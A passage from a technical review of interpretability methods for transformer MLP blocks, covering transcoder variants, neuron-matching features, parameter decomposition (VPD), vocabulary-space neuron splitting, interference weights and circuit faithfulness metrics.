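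Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders in this way on Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One prompt ends with "Someone who handles financial records is", which the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". Features for "accountant" were already active at "is", and they fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. In prompts where a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the activations of such features by five made "an" more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so much of the influence went through intermediate features, which matches the path found with the transcoders.

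### Skip, cross-layer and Jacobian variants

**Skip transcoders** add a matrix that maps the input directly to the output:

TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

The matrix can compute whatever part of the block is linear, so the features only have to approximate the rest. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares this design with ordinary transcoders and with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The table shows some of the results with 32 active features per token. In the fuzzing test, a judge model reads a feature's description and decides whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The last column is the increase in the transformer's loss when the substitute's output replaces the original.

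| Model | Substitute | Fuzzing accuracy | Detection accuracy | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder's features were more interpretable than the SAE's, but it damaged the model slightly more. It also had the harder task, because it had to predict the block's output from its input, while an SAE receives the output and only has to compress it. The skip transcoder did better on both interpretability and damage to the model. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the skip matrix to future work. In a nearly linear block, such as those that Whipp found, that matrix could produce most of the approximation's output.

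**Cross-layer transcoders** let a feature write to several layers. A feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer m is then

ŷ_m = W_1→m z_1 + W_2→m z_2 + … + W_m→m z_m

where z_ℓ contains the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ. In a model with 26 layers, this takes 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. The reason for the extra cost is redundancy. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders tend to rediscover a persistent feature at each layer, so one concept appears as several units in an explanation. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it once.

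**Jacobian SAEs**, which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original MLP block. They train one SAE on its input and another on its output, with an extra penalty on the connections between them:

|x − x̂|² + |y − ŷ|² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Here y is the block's output, and J_ij is the effect of a small change in input feature j on output feature i. The penalty pushes each output feature to depend on only a few input features. With 32,000 features on each side, J would have about a trillion entries over a batch of 1,000 tokens. But if only 32 features are active on each side, at most 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero, and training the pair of SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

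A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger change by subtracting 1 from the activations of input features, which had a median of 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of feature pairs, the change in the output feature was almost exactly what the derivative predicted. The block was therefore close to linear along most of these individual connections. The experiments covered one plain MLP block at a time, in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. *Sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoders*, an early-stage project, applies a similar idea across layers by letting each feature depend on only a few earlier ones.

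### What each measure rewards

Researchers use several measures to compare substitutes:

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained | Squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's output | Matching the directions in which the output varies most |
| KL divergence | Distance between the next-token probabilities before and after substitution | Keeping the model's predictions |
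| Number of active features (L0) | Average count per token | Short explanations |
| Interpretability score | Accuracy of a judge who sees a feature's description or example texts | Features with recognisable triggers |
| Jacobian alignment | Cosine between the Jacobians of the substitute and the MLP | Responding to small changes as the MLP does |

A substitute can improve on one measure much more than on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested two transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, both from Gemma Scope 2, an open collection from Google DeepMind. The one with more active features left about a third less variance unexplained than the sparser one (10.6 per cent compared with 15.6), while its KL divergence was nearly three quarters lower (1.23 compared with 4.59). This fits the previous section's finding that the directions with the most variance are not always the ones that matter for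 the model's predictions.

The result also depends on how many blocks a researcher replaces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests. In the mildest, a substitute replaces one MLP and the rest of the model stays intact. In another, substitutes replace all the MLPs, but each still receives the input it would have had in the original model. In the hardest, each substitute receives a stream that already contains the errors of the earlier ones. Substitutes that exactly copied each block's computation would do about equally well in all three tests. In practice, errors have a large effect. When a cross-layer transcoder replaces all of a model's MLPs, the model's top prediction stays the same on only about 50 per cent of prompts from the Pile, according to Barez and colleagues.

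### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many of the most active transcoder features do not differ from the neurons they replace. They examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. If transcoders have better units than neurons, most of their features should differ from those neurons.

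They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector has a high cosine similarity with one of an MLP neuron's two effective input directions (see "What makes an MLP neuron fire") and its decoder vector has a high cosine similarity with the same neuron's output vector. The cutoff is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders, the features that match a neuron form a distinct cluster, so the category isn't just an artifact of the cutoff.

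Neuron features are a minority of all features but are active more than ten times as often as the others on average. Their share still depends on the cutoff and the choice of layers:

| Transcoder for | Share of features, two thirds of the way through (cutoff 0.6) | Share of activations, same layer (cutoff 0.6) | Share of activations, second half of the model (cutoff 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
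| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

With the stricter cutoff, neuron features account for more than half of late activations in 7 of the 13 transcoders, and their share no longer increases with model size in the Gemma family. In the first half of each model, they account for between 10 and 46 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

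A neuron feature is active less often than the neuron it copies, typically about a third as often in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It may therefore be easier to interpret simply because it leaves out many of the neuron's activations.

Three further results concern the features that do not match neurons, and the first compares Jacobians. A transcoder's Jacobian at a given input is the sum over its active features of d_i e_iᵀ, the outer product of the feature's decoder and encoder vectors. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this sum had a cosine of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The features that match neurons also reached about 0.3 on their own, while the rest together reached only about 0.05. A feature that matches a neuron is bound to score well on this test, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. But features that correctly combined several neurons could still have matched the MLP's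 Jacobian when summed, and the features that do not match neurons failed to do so.

Even a cosine of 0.3 is not very high. Keeping only the MLP's k most active neurons, where k is the number of active features in the transcoder, requires no training and gave a cosine 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's in late layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature that reflects something in the model should appear in both. With TopK and 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, and about half of them were neuron features. A transcoder 32 times larger therefore had only about twice as many reproducible features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations count separately.

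JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. Of the 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred in the second run but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they cannot explain these features. Their conclusion that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP therefore fits TopK transcoders better than JumpReLU ones.

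The third result suggests that some of the instability comes from incomplete training. In the TopK transcoder, neuron features had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions, while the other features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors at neuron directions, 92 per cent of them ended training with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11 per cent from a random start. The unexplained variance rose only from 19.5 to 20.9 per cent, and the KL divergence fell slightly. So two quite different sets of features can approximate the same block about equally well.

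### Pruned neurons as a substitute

To test whether neurons could replace the transcoder altogether, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, usually between 32 and 128, and set the others to zero. Without further changes, this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained variance was above 100 per cent, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction was still considerably worse. Adding more trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn helps match the MLP's output but has little effect on the model's behaviour.

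The correction was trained partly on KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction, so some of the advantage in this comparison may come from the training target. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises the same concern about its own comparison with transcoders and controls for it by retraining the transcoders on KL divergence.

### What transcoders find that neurons miss

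Transcoder features are better than neurons at isolating specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished it from the same two words in other combinations. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the pair for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The neurons still distinguished the pairs well from the other combinations, so a unit can be a good classifier for a concept without being specific to it.

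This advantage depends on how the transcoder was built. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6 per cent for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7 per cent for one with a Matryoshka objective, which also trains smaller subsets of the features to work on their own. Neurons in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 20.1 per cent, perhaps because such models have many more neurons.

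On broader concepts, such as sentiment or programming language, neurons did at least as well as transcoder features. Over 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron beat the best single feature on average in all eight models tested, though only slightly in Llama 3.1 8B.

Transcoder features can also combine several neurons and respond more specifically than any of them. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders had features that seemed to respond only to "red". A combination of four neurons' output vectors approximated the decoder vector of one such feature with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The Gemma Scope transcoder, however, represented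 the same prompt with copies of the three neurons.

Transcoders also do better than neurons at weaker activations, as described earlier. Paulo and colleagues found that, as activations weakened, descriptions of transcoder features lost accuracy more slowly than descriptions of SAE features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski list many limits to their work. They studied mostly English text, base models without chat training, and only strong activations of neurons. They tested faithfulness only with small changes to the input, so a feature that fails the test might still predict the effect of a larger intervention. They relied on automatic judges throughout. Their main set of transcoders does not cover mixture-of-experts models, where a first experiment went poorly. In one layer of Qwen 3.5 35B, a transcoder had neuron features for only 25.6 per cent of neurons. They advise against using transcoders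 on mixture-of-experts models, or with fewer than four times as many features as neurons. Their results on arithmetic and line breaks are in "Case study: numbers, arithmetic and line lengths".

### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high interpretability scores show that a method has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They then trained SAEs on the residual stream and scored 100 features from each SAE.

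In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. In a further control, the trained model received a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, and its scores fell almost to chance. So the scores in the random networks seem to come from regularities in the text. This may be because words and topics are already sparse in language and a random network largely preserves this structure.

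Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random networks differ in how closely their features are tied to particular tokens. Most features in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Fuzzing scores differed more between trained and random networks in the smallest models.

Jacobian SAEs provide a second reply, which concerns MLP blocks directly. Their connections were much sparser in a trained Pythia-410M than in the same model with random weights, so training seems to give MLP blocks a structure that interpretability scores alone can't detect. Heap and colleagues' result means that a claim about learned computation needs evidence beyond a good description, such as a comparison with the model's own weights, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's Jacobian test. It doesn't show that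 SAE features in trained models are meaningless.

### Error terms, splitting and absorption

No transcoder reproduces an MLP exactly. The difference between the real output and the predicted one is the error term, which *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* also calls an error node when it is part of a circuit. To explain a model's behaviour on one prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation and add the error term back at each layer. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

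This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder with no active features would also match exactly, with the error terms containing the whole MLP output. A more useful measure is how much of the explanation goes through the features rather than the error terms. Adding the errors back stops mistakes from accumulating across layers and shows how much remains unexplained. But the errors come from the original run, so they may be wrong once a researcher changes a feature.

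Sparsity can also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, a larger set of features replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of its own examples. A model might have a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" feature also writes the information that the word starts with L, the general feature can stay off, so one fewer feature is active. Someone reading the general feature's description would wrongly expect it to be active on "lion".

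Paulo and colleagues found absorption about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that neither problem appears in their transcoders by default. They found that a matched neuron usually has two neuron features, one for each sign. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Paulo and colleagues used a test based on first letters, while the count of neuron features leaves out general features that match no neuron. Paulo and colleagues suggest Matryoshka training as a possible remedy.

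### Matching the output by a different mechanism

A substitute can match an MLP's outputs closely without sharing its internal mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP with the same architecture and width as layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B to imitate that layer. The imitation explained 97.7 per cent of the variance, but only 72.6 per cent of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it.

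*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, shows how sparsity can encourage such differences. The original model computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. A transcoder trained to imitate it normally learns the correct solution, with one feature for each sign of each coordinate. Olah then repeated one input, p, which has a 1 in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. When p made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects p and writes p. This feature handles p with one activation instead of three, although the original model does not treat p specially.

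For example, a feature that writes p × ReLU(p · x − 2) gives the correct output for p, because p · p is 3. The table shows the first three coordinates for two other inputs near p:

| Input | Correct output | Output of the memorised feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.3, 1, 1) | (1.3, 1, 1) | (1.3, 1.3, 1.3) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row, changing one coordinate wrongly changes all three outputs. The Jacobian shows this error even though the output for p is correct. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorised feature in the toy model. In a real model, Olah would not expect or want the two Jacobians to match exactly, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that don't belong to the active features. This is also a reason not to treat an alignment of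 1 as the target in Shabalin and Piotrowski's results.

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge, because one feature can write the outputs of many layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

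e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is active only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features activated on combinations of the four inputs and wrote the second layer's answer directly, like a lookup table. In the real network, the second layer depends on the intermediate results, and removing them breaks the computation. Transcoders trained separately on each layer did represent this intermediate step.

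Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, because letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. A common penalty multiplies a feature's activity by the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2. Four separate features that each write one of those vectors would have a total length of 4.

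In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained separately for each layer had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods led to different explanations of how the model recites "sell" from a widely used software licence. The separate transcoders had a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against it changed the prediction to "selling". In an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". Lange and colleagues found no matching feature in the cross-layer transcoder, so its explanation made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

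They accept that the correct account for Gemma is unknown and that the cross-layer transcoder could be right. A lookup table for the toy network is also unusually small, because the network has only 16 possible inputs. One commenter argued that a different internal computation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different computations. The commenter's standard would be enough for predicting a model's behaviour, but not for finding out whether it performed an intermediate step.

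Shabalin and Piotrowski's preliminary results agree with Lange and colleagues'. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote mostly to later layers tended to be the least similar to any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Lange and colleagues propose penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers, but they had not tested either change systematically. Another commenter tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

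## Decomposing the weights of an MLP block

Researchers fit transcoders to activations recorded on a set of texts, so what the transcoders learn depends partly on the texts chosen. The weights of an MLP block are the same for every input, so a claim derived from them alone would also hold for texts nobody has collected. But the weights are large matrices with no obvious way to divide them into parts. One option is to split them by neuron, and researchers use the methods below to look for others.

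### Bilinear MLPs

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the SiLU:

MLP(x) = W_down ( W_gate x ⊙ W_up x )

Each neuron's activation is then exactly the gate term times the up term, which an ordinary gated neuron only approximates, and only when its gate is open. Now pick a direction d in the output, such as the one that raises the logit of "Dublin". The block's output along d is a weighted sum of products of input coordinates, so a single symmetric matrix Q describes it:

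d · MLP(x) = xᵀ Q x = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + …

The vectors v_k are the eigenvectors of Q, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and the numbers λ_k are the corresponding eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output along d.

Suppose a block has two neurons, one with activation x₁x₂ and the other with activation x₁², and that each unit of activation adds 4 and 3 respectively to the output along d. Q then has the rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). Its eigenvectors point along (2, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and along (1, −2), with eigenvalue −1:

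4x₁x₂ + 3x₁² = 4 (2x₁ + x₂)² / 5 − (x₁ − 2x₂)² / 5

The input (2, 1) gives 20 and the input (1, −2) gives −5. The x₁x₂ neuron alone would have the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the eigenvectors describe what the neurons compute together. Because of the squares, x and −x always give the same output.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found interpretable low-rank structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, meaning that a few eigenvectors account for most of Q. They also report that bilinear MLPs perform competitively with the usual kinds of MLP.

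However, almost no existing language model has bilinear MLPs. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) shows that fine-tuning can turn a SiLU model into a bilinear one with the loss expected of a model that was bilinear from the start. The eigenvectors then describe the converted model, which may compute its outputs differently from the original. Deep models are also a problem, because tracing eigenvectors back through earlier layers multiplies their number by the stream's dimension at every layer. Three layers with 768 dimensions would give about 450 million. Finally, the eigenvectors come from the weights alone, but it takes data to check whether the residual stream ever points along them. If it never does, even an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue has no effect.

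### From neurons to other rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary MLP blocks. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices U Vᵀ. Each rank-one matrix outputs U scaled by the dot product of its input with V.

W_in is already such a sum, with one term per neuron. In each term, V is the neuron's reading weights, and U is zero except for a 1 in the neuron's position. But infinitely many other sums give the same matrix, including some whose terms each spread over hundreds of neurons. To choose among them, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the components add up to the original weights, that as few of them as possible are necessary on any given input, and that each is as simple as possible.

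Apollo Research (2025) tested the original version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on three toy networks whose correct decomposition was known. Two of them performed more computations than they had neurons. The method largely recovered the right components, but each component was as large as the whole network, so decomposing a language model this way would take far too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* made the components rank-one and confined each of them to a single matrix. It also trained a second network to predict which components are needed for each input, and checked the predictions by randomly weakening the components predicted to be unnecessary.

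Because the components must add up to the original weights, parameter decomposition can't always give each feature its own component. Suppose a matrix multiplies everything in a plane by 5, and the model represents three features in that plane, at 120 degrees to one another. With one component per feature, the components add up to the matrix only if each multiplies its feature by 3.33. When one feature is present alone, its component then supplies only two thirds of the output, and the other two components supply the rest. Components with a factor of 5 would each be sufficient alone, but their sum would be 50 per cent too large. Parameter decomposition would have to use two components that together cover the whole plane, which would describe the matrix accurately but wouldn't separate the three features.

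### VPD on a four-layer language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire applied the approach to a complete language model. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, has the following training loop:

1. For each token, a separate network gives every component c an importance g_c between 0 (not needed) and 1 (needed).
2. Multiply each component by a mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. A needed component stays fully on, while an unneeded one can be on, off or in between.
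3. Run the model with the masked components in place of its weights, and penalise any difference between its predictions and the original ones.

The full training objective has five terms:

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_difference

The first two measure the change in predictions, one with r_c chosen at random and the other with r_c chosen by an adversary that searches for the most damaging values. L_importance penalises the total importance, so that each token needs few components. L_frequency penalises one component that matters half the time more than two that each matter a quarter of the time. Without it, a component could combine two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. L_difference keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights.

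Testing so many combinations rules out decompositions that contain one invented component per training text. Each component would produce the right output for its own text only, much like the lookup table that a cross-layer transcoder learned in the previous section. Such a decomposition would pass a test that switched off all the unneeded components together, but it would fail with partial masks, because thousands of irrelevant components would stay partly on and ruin the output.

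The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with a plain MLP of 3,072 neurons. VPD could use up to 38,912 components for the 24 attention and MLP matrices. Only 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The model has 12,288 neurons in total, so its MLP blocks must have fewer live components than neurons. The gap is wider when neurons are counted as rank-one terms, because each neuron corresponds to two, one in W_in and one in W_out. The layer 1 MLP has only 462 live components for its 3,072 neurons, but Bushnaq and colleagues call that layer's decomposition "somewhat pathological". The section "How far neurons correspond to single concepts" discusses whether such counts are evidence against superposition.

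When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. The small number in use therefore doesn't seem to result from having too few available. By contrast, the number of live transcoder features grew roughly in line with the size of the transcoder.

They validated the decomposition by measuring the model's loss with different components switched on:

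| Components switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Needed components fully, others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The original model had a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the needed components alone give a noticeably worse model. The decomposition did less well on the adversarial test, where the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded components therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they argue that complete robustness is too much to expect, because unused mechanisms each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an adversary can keep only the noise that points in one direction.

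VPD needed fewer active components than conventionally trained transcoders to reach the same loss. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders on the model's predictions, though VPD's results then depended less on how the test was run. In a small editing experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues changed one component by hand to make the model complete emoticons with "o", but conventional fine-tuning still worked better. They had chosen emoticons because few components seemed to be involved.

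VPD's main limitation for MLP blocks is that it decomposes W_in and W_out separately and doesn't account for the nonlinearity between them. A component of W_in can feed many neurons, and each neuron applies its nonlinearity to the total from all components, so the joint effect of two components is not the sum of their separate effects. In a preliminary measurement on the first MLP, most pairs of components interacted weakly, but a few components interacted with almost all the others. VPD also requires a lot of compute. Based on its listed dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

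VPD also depends on data. The components add up to weights that apply to every input, but how those weights are divided depends on which components the model needed on the training text, so two mechanisms that every token uses would be hard to tell apart.

### Splitting one neuron into vocabulary channels

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, keep the neuron as the unit and divide its weight vectors instead. Their method, ROTATE, starts from the token scores that the logit lens gives for a weight vector. If the vector represents one concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near the average. Kurtosis measures this:

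kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 1,000. To check the idea, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

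Given a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

ROTATE obtains v by reflecting the neuron's weight vector w. A reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps v close to w. The resulting v is a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search finds a different channel, and repeats this 50 times.

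Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers. To measure faithfulness, they had a language model write texts that matched a channel's description and texts that didn't, and checked whether the matching ones activated the neuron significantly more. To measure completeness, a judge had to pick the right channel's description out of five for a text that strongly activated the neuron. They compared ROTATE with the SAE features most similar to the weight vector:

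| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, best SAE | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Random channels scored about 0.2 on both tests. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had learned to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split up weight vectors. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's channels still failed the faithfulness test.

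Removing a channel from a neuron's gate weights brought the activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on the others. Some drop was inevitable because each text was assigned to the channel that best matched its residual stream, so the small effect on the other texts is more informative. On the output side, removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens in the model's descriptions of the output vector by 87 to 90 per cent.

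Avrahamy and colleagues then combined the channels into descriptions of whole neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On moderately strong activations, a judge preferred these to Choi and colleagues' descriptions in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. Against a baseline that combined top examples with top tokens, ROTATE's descriptions were nearly tied on the strongest activations and did better on weaker ones.

ROTATE finds its channels without running the model on any text, but the channel descriptions in these tests also drew on texts that matched each channel, from a sample of two million tokens. The method depends on concepts showing up as groups of tokens, so it would be a poor fit for neurons that regulate confidence.

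### Interference weights

Even if every unit had a clear meaning, the connections between units could still be misleading. Researchers often call the fixed dot product that links two units a virtual weight. Because all units share a residual stream with relatively few dimensions, most virtual weights can't be zero. Some are therefore large without doing anything useful, and these are called interference weights. An earlier note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied them in a toy network.

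In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its embedding and unembedding matrices contain 2.1 million numbers but determine 16.8 million virtual weights from input tokens to output logits, so training can't set all the virtual weights independently. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the whole model of 2.9 million parameters expands into about 331 million virtual weights.

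They score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Var_p(a)

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is weighted by the predicted probabilities p. For example, a weight that adds 2 to one token's logit scores 0.18 if the token's probability is 10 per cent, but only 0.00002 if it is 0.001 per cent. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

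In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, though its effectiveness is only about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". The weights to "T" and "E" rank first and second by effectiveness. This example involves only tokens and logits, so a faulty transcoder can't explain the large weight to "utions".

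Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, which was helpful. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic script. For a feature active on line breaks, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but an opposite contribution through attention almost cancelled them. Looking at only one of these paths would have suggested that the feature tracks position.

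Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million weights, far more parameters than the original model had. On average, nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make the model much sparser. They think progress depends on finding better units. They expect similar interference between the components that VPD finds.

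Sorting useful weights from interference took hundreds of millions of tokens of text, so the method still has some of the dependence on data that reading the weights was supposed to avoid. The connection from "IN" to "utions" counts as interference because of what follows "IN" in the training data. But it is still part of the model, and it could affect the prediction on an unusual input where "utions" was already a plausible continuation.

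## Measuring which neurons and features matter on a given task

Thousands of neurons are active when Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are", but their weights and top-activating examples don't show which ones are needed to make "are" more likely than "is". To find out, researchers change activations and measure the effect on the output, or estimate that effect with gradients. They are looking for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour.

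### From a behaviour to a circuit

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a task and collect prompts, often in pairs that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
2. Choose a metric m. This is usually the difference between two logits, here "are" minus "is". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a verb comes next, then drops out.
3. Choose the units, for example neurons or transcoder features. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.
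4. Score each unit's contribution to m.
5. Keep the highest-scoring units, ablate all the others, and measure m again.

Two numbers summarise the result. Let m(M) be the metric for the intact model, m(C) its value with only the circuit's units intact, m(M∖C) its value with only the other units intact, and m(∅) its value with every unit ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

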